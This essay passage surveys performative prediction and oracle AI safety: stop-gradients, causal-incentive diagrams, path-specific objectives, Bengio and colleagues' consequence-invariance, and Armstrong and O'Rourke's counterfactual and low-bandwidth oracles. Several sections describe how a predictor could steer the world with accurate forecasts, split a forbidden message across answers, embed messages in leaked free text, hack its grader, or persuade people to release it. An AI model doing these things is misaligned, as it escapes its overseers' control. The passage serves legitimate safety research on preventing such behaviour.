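Konek and Levinstein's test resembles ratifiability, an older idea in practical decision theory. Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) recounts that Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to handle problems in which an act is evidence about the world without affecting it. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to a person who has decided on it. A credence that passes the test is ratifiable in the same sense. If the credence is a single probability and the score is strictly proper, it is also performatively stable.

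If a bribed Emily is certain that no child is there and that the other ten will come out, her own credences imply an expected penalty of zero. Under a strictly proper score, any coherent set of credences has the lowest expected penalty when that penalty is calculated from those same credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle that a person who knows the objective chances must use them to estimate accuracy, even where her credences differ from them. They concede that the principle isn't fully general, since a bribe could require false beliefs about the chances themselves.

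### Objections to ignoring the effects

Emily knows that her honest credences are less accurate than others she could have had. If accuracy is what makes beliefs good, it seems strange for rationality to require the honest ones. Konek and Levinstein answer by comparing this to choosing a gift. A man could make sure that his partner wants her birthday present by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. The gift would match her desire very well, but this is not what people mean by choosing a good gift.

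They also argue that counting effects would make far too many things a matter of epistemic rationality. Building the Large Hadron Collider gave physicists more accurate beliefs, but a government that declined to fund it would not have been epistemically irrational. They accept that a person who cares only about accuracy has a practical reason to take Emily's bribe, but deny that the resulting belief would be epistemically rational. They therefore don't dispute Greaves's arithmetic, only whether it measures epistemic rationality.

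Not everyone accepts this division. Richard Roth's *Counterfactualism Handout* defends norms based on what would be true if a person held the belief, rather than the "actualist" norm of believing what is in fact true. The actualist norm does seem incomplete in Leap, because there is no fixed chance for Bob's credence to match until he settles on one, and after that any credence he settled on will match. Konek and Levinstein accept that their account identifies which states are bad to be in and gives only indirect guidance on what to do.

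### When no credence is stable

Konek and Levinstein also consider a harsher version of Promotion. The boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 50%, and certain to refuse if it is 50% or more. At 40% she knows that she will get the promotion, so her credence should be 100%. At 60% she knows that she won't, so it should be zero. Every credence fails the test. The case has the same structure as the epidemic example, with Alice in place of the officials.

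They accept that Alice is irrational whatever she believes, but attribute this to her situation. They compare her to a woman with two buttons whose payouts depend on her preferences. Whichever button she prefers pays $50, and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other pays nothing. No set of preferences is right for her either, but few people would think this refutes decision theory.

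Michael Caie found cases that need no boss, because the belief affects the truth by definition. *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani, 2014) discusses a sentence that is true exactly when Annie's credence in it is not at least 50%. The sentence can be true without contradiction, for instance if her credence is 30%, so it isn't a version of the liar paradox. But Caie shows that if Annie is certain of how the sentence works, her beliefs can't be calibrated, whatever her credence in it. She would therefore be irrational under any rule that requires rational credences to be capable of calibration.

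Counting effects does give Annie an answer, but the most accurate credences break the laws of probability. Suppose she has a credence of 50% in the sentence and 100% in its negation. The sentence is then false, so her total Brier penalty is 0.25. If her two credences add up to 100%, as the laws of probability require, the lowest penalty she can get is 0.5. Caie explored this conflict between accuracy and the laws of probability in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013). It is a problem for accuracy-first philosophers, who had hoped to derive those laws from the pursuit of accuracy.

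Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational person should suspend judgment about such sentences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) offers a different solution for an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them. Such a reasoner may encounter a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 50%. The reasoner learns its own probabilities only to within a margin that shrinks over time, so its probability for the sentence can approach 50% without the reasoner knowing which side it is on. This avoids contradiction, but a probability near 50% is still a poor guide to a sentence that is definitely true or false.

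### How far the analogy with training goes

For a single forecast, the philosophical dispute comes down to one symbol. Let p be the current credence, r an alternative, and S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) the scores r receives if the event happens or doesn't. Konek and Levinstein's comparison uses

f(p) S(r, 1) + (1 − f(p)) S(r, 0),

whereas the comparison that counts effects uses

f(r) S(r, 1) + (1 − f(r)) S(r, 0).

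In the upper line, the chance stays at f(p) as r varies. A stop-gradient in the training code also holds the chance fixed, so each update moves the forecast in the direction that this comparison favours. Updates stop only at a credence that passes the test, so blind training imitates the norm of holding the outcome fixed while choosing the report.

Like blind training, the norm allows a person to know about their own influence. Alice has to work out how her boss will react to know her chance of promotion, but she isn't supposed to choose her credence to influence that reaction.

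The imitation is also incomplete because the norm applies to a finished state of belief, which training may never reach. If developers refit a predictor completely after each round in Promotion, a forecast of 30% is followed by one of 70%, then 30% again. With small updates, the forecast would settle at 50%. With the harsher boss, small updates would keep the forecast hovering around 50% indefinitely, even though each outcome would be certain once the forecast was out.

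Training also has to hold fixed the outcomes of questions other than the one being answered. Emily's belief about the child in front of her doesn't affect whether that child is there, and the bribe works entirely through the belief's effect on the other ten children. A procedure that ignored each answer's influence on its own question, but rewarded the predictor for its total score across all eleven questions, could still teach it to take the bribe.

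Developers can decide what to reward without settling what rationality requires. If Greaves is right that a consistent pursuer of accuracy would deny that there is a child in front of her, that is a reason to avoid training a predictor to pursue accuracy in that way.

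## What it means for training to be blind to consequences

Developers could cut the link between the newspaper AI's forecast and its reward at several points. Researchers describe the resulting procedures in similar words, but a procedure can be blind in one sense and still reward the AI for influencing what happens.

A stop-gradient makes each update blind to the effects of the model's predictions, but the choice among checkpoints can still depend on those effects. Blind training therefore needs a rule about selection as well as a rule about gradients.

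Training can be blind to consequences and still teach the predictor how forecasts influence outcomes. Suppose the training questions include "How likely is a bank run if the newspaper prints 10%?" and "How likely is a bank run if the newspaper prints 90%?", and the right answers are 10% and 90%. Each question fixes the printed forecast in advance, so the predictor's answer can't affect the outcome that decides its score. The predictor could learn how every printed forecast affects the chance of a run without ever gaining from a bank's failure.

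In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training on questions of this kind, which ask how likely an event would be if the predictor output q, for various values of q. They say that evaluating the answers accurately is an open problem. One difficulty is that the newspaper prints only one number each day, so nobody observes what would have happened if it had printed a different one.

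### Incentives in a causal diagram

A causal diagram can show whether a system stands to gain by influencing something. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the system's decision, its score and the relevant parts of the world as nodes, with arrows for causal influence. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the recommender might get more clicks by showing polarising posts that make the user more predictable. The newspaper's diagram has the same shape, with one arrow from the forecast to the score and a chain of arrows from the forecast through the depositors and the bank run to the score.

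A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if its expected score would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision. (If several policies are optimal, this must hold for all of them.) The crowdfunding website scores best by reporting 80%, which gives the campaign a 68% chance of success and the website an expected penalty of 0.232. If the website still reported 80% but donors behaved as if it had reported 50%, the campaign's chance would be 56% and the expected penalty would rise to 0.304. The website therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the donors' behavior, because its score depends partly on how its forecast affects them.

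Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the score. Developers who remove every such path therefore remove the incentive, however capable the system is. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) applies the same kind of diagram to whole proposals for safe AI to make their objectives and causal assumptions explicit.

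Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the path test into a training method. They call a part of the world delicate if it's hard to write down a good reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part were as it would have been under some default action, so the action can earn credit only through paths that avoid that part.

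Their toy example has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent that developers score as if the person always stayed on the path takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, that agent takes the short way, because it responds to where the person is but has no reason to move them.

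For a forecaster, a path-specific objective gives a different answer from a stop-gradient. Suppose the crowdfunding website's default is to report 50%, which gives the campaign a 56% chance. A path-specific objective would score every report against that 56%, so the best report would be 56%. Publishing that report would raise the real chance to 58.4%. The website would have no incentive to sway donors, but its public forecast would be slightly wrong. Retraining with the outcome held fixed instead settles at 60%, which is correct after publication.

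Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender, in which users become more interested in the topics they see. Neural networks chose the topics and learned from clicks by gradient descent. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. With an ordinary score, this selection favoured networks that had made their users' tastes more predictable. When the researchers instead computed the score as if tastes had never changed, tastes drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This is direct evidence, though only from a simulation, that selection among trained systems can reward influence on users and that changing the selection rule can reduce that influence.

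Tastes still drifted even when topics were chosen at random, because showing someone a topic made them like it more. The researchers say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects the system has no incentive to cause are unlikely to be bad. The bank's survival is a poor candidate for a stable variable, because a forecaster with no incentive to affect it can still ruin the bank by publishing a 90% chance of failure.

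The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't provide this estimate for effects that unfold over more than one time step, so developers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

### Indifference and myopia

An older family of methods tries to make a system indifferent to an event by adjusting its rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the problem these methods address with the example of a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later, at the bar, it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Only 1% of guests face a human identity check, so the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per guest,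 compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

One remedy is to base the drinks reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every identity card. The robot can't change that by handing out more wristbands, so it goes back to judging age as well as it can.

Another remedy makes a system act as if an event Z could never happen. The designer pays a constant reward c whenever Z happens and the normal reward R otherwise. The expected reward is then

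P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (expected R if Z doesn't happen).

If the system can't affect the probability of Z, it can raise this total only by doing better in the cases where Z doesn't happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such a system behaves exactly like one that believes Z is impossible, although its beliefs are unchanged. The proof fails if the system can affect the probability of Z, and a large c would then give it a reason to bring Z about.

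Developers of an oracle could let Z be the event that someone reads the answer. The oracle would then answer as if nobody would ever read it, which is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle. Its answers would describe a world without its influence, whereas the Scientist AI is supposed to include its own influence in the world it describes.

Myopic training, by contrast, rewards each answer only for its own score, not for its effect on the scores of later ones. This rules out Emily's bribe, in which one false belief improves ten others, but not influence within a single question. If developers score the crowdfunding website on one campaign at a time, and count the effect of its report on that campaign, a report of 80% still scores better than one of 60%. Fornasiere and colleagues say the training signal must be myopic and also depend on "the data at hand". The second condition matters because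 the forecast can't change a record that already exists.

### Fixed data and released answers

Bengio and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their rules for training the Scientist AI. Training starts from a fixed dataset D, in which each record is either an established fact or a statement attributed to its source. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which comes from assigning a prior probability to every causal model of the world under consideration and updating those probabilities on D by Bayes' rule. The training objective J is zero for the posterior and positive for any other predictor.

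The prior and D completely determine the posterior, so the predictor's answers cannot change its target. If developers later observe the effects of those answers, they may include the observations in a larger dataset for a new training run, but may not add them to the current run.

The predictor still has to forecast a world that contains its own answers, and it could make serious errors if it treats them as ordinary data. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why, using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whoever opens box 1 finds a prize in it.

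Now the model has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It opens box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, when its real chance is one half:

P(prize | open box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½

The choice is evidence of what the expert knew in the upper line, but not in the lower line, where the model chose without that knowledge. A system can learn from the effects of its own actions, but having taken them gives it no evidence about the hidden causes that guided the expert.

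Ortega and colleagues then ran a longer version, in which a model imitated an expert at a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which arm was best and pulled it 60% of the time, while the model had to find it within 20 rounds. They show three runs in which the model treated its past choices as evidence and three in which it treated them as interventions. In the first three, it settled on a wrong arm twice, and in one of those runs it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. In the other three, it settled on the best arm every time. Six runs are too few to measure how often the error occurs, but the mathematics behind them is general. The error is larger when a model can't observe enough to work out the hidden facts.

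A newspaper's AI could make the same mistake. Suppose it learned from the forecasts of journalists who had seen each bank's books, so that a 90% forecast in its data was a sign of bad loans. If it printed a 90% forecast without seeing the books, and then treated its own forecast as the same sign, it would conclude that the loans were bad. It should conclude only that depositors will read the forecast and react.

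Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to treat released answers as interventions. Adding "do(released forecast = 90%)" to a question may change the predictor's probabilities for later events, but not for anything that could have caused the data in D. They also forbid any learning signal from flowing back through a released answer. Training may include a simulated chain in which the newspaper prints a number, depositors react and the bank fails, but the code must treat the printed number as a constant. Ortega and colleagues use a stop-gradient for the same purpose when a model samples its own actions during training.

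### The ban on rewarding consequences

The central rule is that the objective, the update rule and the choice among checkpoints must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The rule applies whether those consequences are realised, predicted or desired.

Comparing track records after publication breaks the rule because it uses realised consequences. Predicted consequences count too, so developers would also break the rule if they asked a model which of ten checkpoints would cause the fewest bank runs and kept that one, even if they never published a forecast. Giving a bonus to reassuring forecasts because bank runs are bad would break it as well, since that rewards desired consequences.

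Blind training forbids developers from choosing even the checkpoint that would do the least harm, because selecting for good consequences still selects for steering, and it would be hard to see what the network learned about steering as a result. Bengio and colleagues instead move such decisions into code that is separate from the network and that people can audit. That code may withhold a dangerous answer, or choose among several self-fulfilling ones at release, by criteria the developers have written down.

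Under the rule, developers can still penalise a predictor for forecasting consequences *wrongly*. If the posterior gives a 77% chance of a run after the newspaper prints 75%, and the predictor answers 40%, the objective can correct it. The correction depends on how far 40% is from 77%, and would be just as large if a run were good news.

Bengio and colleagues describe one way to write an objective that obeys the rule:

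J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Here Q_past stands for the predictor's beliefs about the data, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it. Q_future stands for the predictor's forecasts of what comes later, including the effects of its answers. The first term fits the explanations to the data, and the second makes the forecasts follow from the explanations. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents the forecasts from changing the explanations.

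A small example shows what the stop-gradient prevents. Suppose the records show that 30% of past rumours led to a run. The predictor's belief about that rate, m, is correct at 0.3, but its forecast for the next rumour, r, is 0.5. Let the objective be

(m − 0.3)² + (r − m)².

An ordinary gradient step lowers r, but it also raises m, because moving m towards r reduces the second term. This brings the predictor's account of the past closer to its forecast but makes that account less accurate. With a stop-gradient on m in the second term, only r moves. In this example, r and m both eventually reach 0.3 with or without the stop-gradient. In a large network, something else might keep the forecast from moving, and then the false belief about the past could persist.

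The construction assumes that the mechanisms at work in the future also operated in the past. Otherwise, explanations of old data would be of little use for predicting new events. In particular, D must include examples of people reacting to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the data.

### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

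The ban is a rule for people who write training code. Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical condition, based on the idea that a disinterested predictor should not favour one future over another that is equally probable.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin after the dataset closes, and the result will decide which of two otherwise identical towns gets a new factory. Take every possible future and exchange heads for tails, together with everything that follows from the toss. The past stays the same, and each future is exactly as probable as the one that takes its place. Call any reshuffle with these two features σ. For an event y, let σy be the event that takes its place, so that if y is "the factory goes to the first town", σy is "the factory goes to the second". Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled question. The condition then comes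 in three versions, each of which must hold for every such σ:

- A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for all its questions.
- An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if it moves from σQ to σQ′ with the same probability as it moves from Q to Q′.

Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on the objective and the training process, not on every version of the predictor. A network that starts from random numbers will make lopsided errors, so it will almost certainly fail the form of the condition that applies to predictors. The condition on training requires that the process add no preference of its own.

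An objective that rewards a particular future fails the test. Suppose two predictors, Q₁ and Q₂, are equally accurate, but J scores Q₂ higher because releasing it makes the first town more likely to get the factory. The mirror image of Q₂ makes the second town more likely to get the factory, so J must score it below the mirror image of Q₁. But an invariant J gives each predictor the same score as its mirror image, so it would have to score Q₂ both above and below Q₁, which is impossible.

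The Bayesian posterior passes. Write P for the prior. For any reshuffle σ,

P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy, σx, D) / P(σx, D) = P(y, x, D) / P(x, D) = P(y | x, D).

The middle step works because σ both leaves the dataset unchanged and preserves prior probabilities. The posterior depends on a future only through that future's probability given the past, and σ exchanges only futures that are equally probable given the past.

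### A walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues show what the condition excludes with a random walk. A counter starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at each turn. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability q that the step will go right. Nature then draws a number η evenly from between 0 and 1, and the counter moves

right if η < clamp(q), and left otherwise.

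The function clamp(q) equals q when q lies between ¼ and ¾, and otherwise equals the nearer of those two limits. The chance of a step to the right is therefore exactly q for any forecast from 25% to 75%, and every such forecast is self-fulfilling. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round. A forecast of q would then produce a chance of 1 − q, and only 50% would be self-fulfilling, which contradicts the rest of the example.)

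A predictor can steer this counter while giving only correct forecasts. To bring it to +3 and keep it nearby, the predictor publishes 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +3 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Checking the forecasts for accuracy would not reveal the steering.

The symmetry condition does reveal it. Reflect the whole future around 0: replace each η with 1 − η, and replace the forecast at each position with 100% minus the forecast at the opposite position. Every step to the right becomes a step to the left. If the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely, the reflected future is as probable as the original. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore be its own mirror image, which means

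Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

| Position | Steering towards +3 | Mirror image | Steering towards 0 | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −1 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| +4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A predictor that steers the counter towards +3 fails, because the mirror image of that behaviour is steering towards −3, and a predictor that steers towards −3 fails for the same reason. A predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. A predictor also passes if it pulls the counter towards +3 when the counter is on the right and towards −3 when the counter is on the left, since chance decides which target the counter ends up near.

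The reflection is around 0 only because the counter was at 0 when the predictor was released. That starting position is in the past, so the reflection has to leave it unchanged. If the walk had begun at +3, the reflection would be around +3, and steering towards +3 would satisfy the condition. In this example, then, the condition permits a predictor that keeps steering the world back to its state at release.

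Extra randomness can close that gap. In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring, and after the predictor is released, a random draw moves the counter to any position on the ring with equal probability. Reshuffling the draw can exchange any starting position for any other. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an invariant predictor can't distinguish between the positions, so it can't drive the counter towards any particular one.

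### What the definition leaves open

The condition is only as neutral as the prior. The mirror argument assumed a prior that made all possible forecasts equally likely. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the predictor publishing the forecasts that steer towards +3, the reflection would no longer preserve prior probabilities, so it wouldn't count as a permitted reshuffle. Because the steering forecasts are self-fulfilling, the posterior would match them and still satisfy the condition. Bengio and colleagues recognise this dependence and say that no definition satisfied by the posterior could avoid it. They respond by choosing a broad prior that favours short descriptions of the world and so contains many symmetries.

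The condition also imposes no constraint where the world has no suitable symmetry. For example, the bank's fixed points are at 10%, 60% and 90%, and exchanging runs for non-runs would move them to 10%, 40% and 90%, which describes different depositors. That exchange therefore isn't a permitted reshuffle and can't be used to show that a predictor favours failure over survival. Subtler reshuffles exist because the bank's fate also depends on future chance events. But the protection they give depends on how many there are and whether the predictor's questions can express them, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

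A predictor can treat all futures alike and still be useless, for example by answering 50% to every question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the same problem for indifference methods. A designer can always make an agent indifferent by removing everything it gets rewards for, but then the reward no longer guides its behaviour. Invariance therefore has to be combined with an objective that rewards accuracy.

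Outsiders can't easily check for it either. To prove a violation, a tester would have to find a reshuffle that preserves the prior over an entire model of the world, then show that the predictor answers some question and its reshuffled counterpart differently. This is easy when the model describes a counter on a number line, but hard when it describes an economy. Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to certify from behaviour alone, but believe developers could build it into the objective, for instance by giving each question the same weight in training as its reshuffled counterparts.

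The most serious uncertainty is how the symmetry relates to the ban. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective which rewards particular futures breaks both, but they leave the exact relationship to future work. They also haven't yet shown that their objective with separate past and future terms meets the formal condition. This matters because the paper later bounds how often training produces a dangerous predictor, and the argument that this bound is small relies on training having no signal towards particular consequences.

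The random walk suggests that the symmetry can't replace the ban. Suppose developers scored each published forecast against the step that followed it. A forecast of 50% would have an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, while 75% and 25% would each have one of about 0.19. Training would favour a predictor that publishes 75% when the counter is to the right of 0 and 25% when it is to the left, which drives the counter further and further from 0. Yet this predictor is its own mirror image if it publishes 50% at 0, and the scoring method gives every predictor the same expected score as its mirror image. The reflection that reveals steering towards +3 therefore doesn't reveal that ordinary accuracy scores reward making the world more predictable. The ban excludes this scoring method because it ranks predictors by what happened after their forecasts came out.

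## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Developers can still grade forecasts against real events without rewarding influence if nobody ever sees the forecasts being graded. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this idea to design the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle earns a reward only when a random event, which they call an erasure, hides its answer from everyone.

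Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement and so bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer.

### How the reward works

If the newspaper's AI were a counterfactual oracle with an erasure rate of 1%, each question would go through these steps:

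1. The newspaper asks for the chance of a run on a certain bank, and the AI writes down an answer.
2. A random draw, which the AI can neither predict nor influence, decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. In 99 cases out of 100, the developers give the AI a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then does the newspaper read the answer and print it.
4. In the remaining case, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens to the bank, and scores it.

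Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it was asked about, and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E equals 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, let q₀ be the chance of the event when nobody reads the forecast. The expected reward for a forecast p is then

P(E) × [q₀ S(p, 1) + (1 − q₀) S(p, 0)].

The influence map f no longer appears. Under the Brier score, the derivative is P(E) × 2(q₀ − p), which is the matching term multiplied by a constant. The influence term is zero because depositors can't react to a number they never see. The best report is therefore q₀, as it is under every strictly proper scoring rule.

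The design also gives a single answer to questions that had several or none. If the chance of a bank run without any forecast is 5%, the counterfactual oracle should answer 5%. In the epidemic example it should answer 100%, because the wave comes if nobody reads a forecast. Publishing that answer would still prevent the wave.

Unlike a path-specific objective, the design doesn't require developers to estimate what would have happened under a default. An erasure makes the default happen, so developers can observe it.

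### The twin diagram and the blank screen

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents the design with a twin network, a causal diagram with two versions of the world. In the actual version, an arrow runs from the oracle's answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. In the counterfactual version, nobody reads the answer, so that arrow is missing. Arrows run to the reward from the answer and the counterfactual state, but not from the actual state. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so by the path test the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

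Koen Holtman's variant, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erases answers only in a model of the world, so real users still see every answer. The oracle learns this model from observation, then edits a copy so that the people in the copy always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the edited copy and shows that answer to the real users.

The oracle has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. Holtman observes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem by acting as exploration, meaning actions a system takes to learn their results. He suggests that an oracle without them could learn from occasions when people received the answer to a different question, which told them no more about the present one than a blank screen would. That may work for unrelated questions,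 but the developers would then be trusting the model's guess about what happens when an answer goes unread, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's method would measure.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the prediction, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. When people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 with the prediction unread, and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8 when people read the prediction.

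The network learned only from erased episodes. Its mean squared error fell to zero on unread answers but not on the answers people read. According to the formula, if a network has learned the unread profits perfectly, its predictions are too low by 30% of the unread profit whenever people read them. For the best company, it predicts 25 and the profit is 32.5. If every company comes up equally often, its mean squared error on read answers is about 19.

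Every company did have a public forecast that would have been correct. For the company that makes 6 when its forecast goes unread, that forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Retraining on published forecasts with the outcome held fixed would have converged to it. The counterfactual oracle gives up that accuracy for an answer that doesn't depend on its own influence. In this example the oracle still ranks the companies correctly, so an investor who only wanted to know which company would do best would lose nothing.

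The experiment illustrates what the answers mean, but it can't show that erasure removes an incentive to steer. The prediction determines profits exactly, so a predictor scored on published answers could not have improved its score by making profits less variable. Its best report would have been the honest fixed point. A harder test would use a case like the bank, where some self-fulfilling forecasts score better than others.

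### Erasure as a choice of training examples

At an erasure rate of 1%, 100 questions yield one training example on average, so a developer who needs 10,000 examples has to ask about a million questions. If the questions are about share prices three months ahead, each example also takes three months to arrive. A higher erasure rate speeds up learning but hides more of the answers that people wanted. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one episode and reward the sum of the scores. This is safe from bribes like Emily's because all the answers are erased together, so a false answer to one question can't make the others easier. But it doesn't change the proportion of answers that become training data.

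The zero reward for read answers can also mislead the oracle during training, because zero is a perfect Brier score. A learning program that treated these zeros as real scores would receive a perfect score for 99% of its answers, whatever they were. In the discussion under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant warned that such data could prevent an oracle from ever learning its task. Another proposed skipping the update whenever people read the answer, and the first agreed that this would work. They also agreed that developers could train the oracle on other data beforehand and use erasures mainly to keep it up to date.

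With that change, as Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an "erasure" just means that the developers have selected the episode for training. The oracle is then an ordinary supervised learner, except that its answers can't affect the outcomes used to grade it, it keeps learning while in use, and the developers choose its training examples at random.

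Paul Christiano had described the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where the important detail is that the system answers before its answer is assigned to training or to use. If the system can't predict the assignment, its answers in training can't differ systematically from its answers in use, so good behaviour in training is evidence of good behaviour in use. Ordinary training data lacks this guarantee because developers collect it earlier and under different conditions.

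The guarantee is statistical, so it is weak for rare answers. If an oracle gave a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, then at a 1% erasure rate people would read on average 99 such answers for each one that appeared in training. The guarantee also covers only the answers, not what happens after people read them. An unread answer that would have set off a panic if read gets the same score as a harmless unread answer with the same number in it.

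Erased episodes do teach the oracle which world to describe. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that an oracle could learn to predict how the world will actually evolve, or how it would evolve without the prediction. Erased episodes can distinguish the two when forecasts can affect the outcome, but records of events that forecasts can't affect are no help. For example, the company makes 6 if nobody reads the forecast. An oracle that expected people to read 99% of its answers, and looked for a self-consistent forecast, would predict about 10.4, and an erased episode would show that this was 4.4 too high.

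### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can learn from every question because its answers are never hidden. It has to choose each answer from a list that its developers believe to be safe. In the extreme case it can only answer yes or no, and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it. The developers score it on what happens after they read the answer.

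Training of this kind offers protection by limiting how much influence the oracle can have, but it isn't blind to consequences, because the oracle still has an incentive to use that influence. Suppose the oracle has to name the company that will make the largest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30% without affecting the others. If nobody hears the answer, the right one is the company that would make 25. But if the oracle names the company that would otherwise have made 20, that company makes 26 and comes first. Any of the top six companies would be a correct answer, and the oracle's choice would decide which one made the most.

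Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. They also require the developers to settle each reward before asking the next question. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. For example, developers might trust any message of up to 5 bits (one of 32 answers) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of the solution. If the developers can't check the first half until they have the second, the two halves might together form a message that the developers would never have put on their list of allowed answers.

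The design does suit some questions that are hard to grade. For example, a funder deciding which research project deserves money could support both the oracle's pick and a project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did.

In a contest that Armstrong ran for good questions to ask an oracle, sandfort suggested combining the designs by hiding a low-bandwidth oracle's answers at random and scoring only the hidden ones. Developers could then run several oracles in a row and stop at the first erasure. With ten oracles and an erasure rate of 1%, they would receive all ten answers about 90% of the time. sandfort didn't claim that this would be safer, and a long series of short answers brings back the danger of a message sent in pieces.

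### Hidden answers that get out

The counterfactual oracle's incentives depend on erased answers having no effects. If an erased answer has a probability δ of leaking, the chance of the event in an erased episode is

(1 − δ) q₀ + δ f(p),

and the influence term returns as (2p − 1) × δ f′(p). For the crowdfunding website, whose map has a slope of 0.4, a leak once in 20 erasures reduces the effective slope to 0.02. Under the Brier score, the best report is then at most one percentage point from the truth. For a forecast that is only a number, occasional leaks do little damage.

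Free text is more worrying because an oracle could accompany an honest forecast with a message to whoever might find it. The message would not lower the oracle's reward if nobody read it and might raise that reward if somebody did, so even a tiny chance of a leak would give a reward-maximising oracle a reason to include it.

A machine must still read the erased answer to score it. In the comments under Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that this machine is part of the physical world, so developers who rely on it being unhackable face the same problem as developers trying to confine a superintelligence. Dai replied that a program that only measures the distance between two stored numbers seems much harder to manipulate than a person. Christiano added that gradient descent would not select for hacking the grader, and that the real question is what goals a trained system might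 develop anyway.

People still read the other 99% of answers, and nothing in the design filters them. In the *Problems* discussion, one participant feared that an untrained oracle, trying out answers more or less at random, might stumble on a message that persuades people to release it. Another thought the chance of this was infinitesimal, because nothing in training favors such a message. The second view seems right for an oracle that learns only from erased answers, at least as long as the learning goes as intended.

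### People who notice that an answer is missing

A missing answer can also influence depositors. If the newspaper prints a forecast every morning and one day leaves the space blank, depositors may conclude that the editors are hiding bad news. Suppose this raises the chance of a run from 5% to 30%. The AI will learn to answer 30%, because that is how often runs happen when its answer is erased. The newspaper will then print 30% on ordinary days, and the real chance of a run will be 24.6%, according to the influence map. If the AI had learned to answer 5%, the real chance would have been 8.5%.

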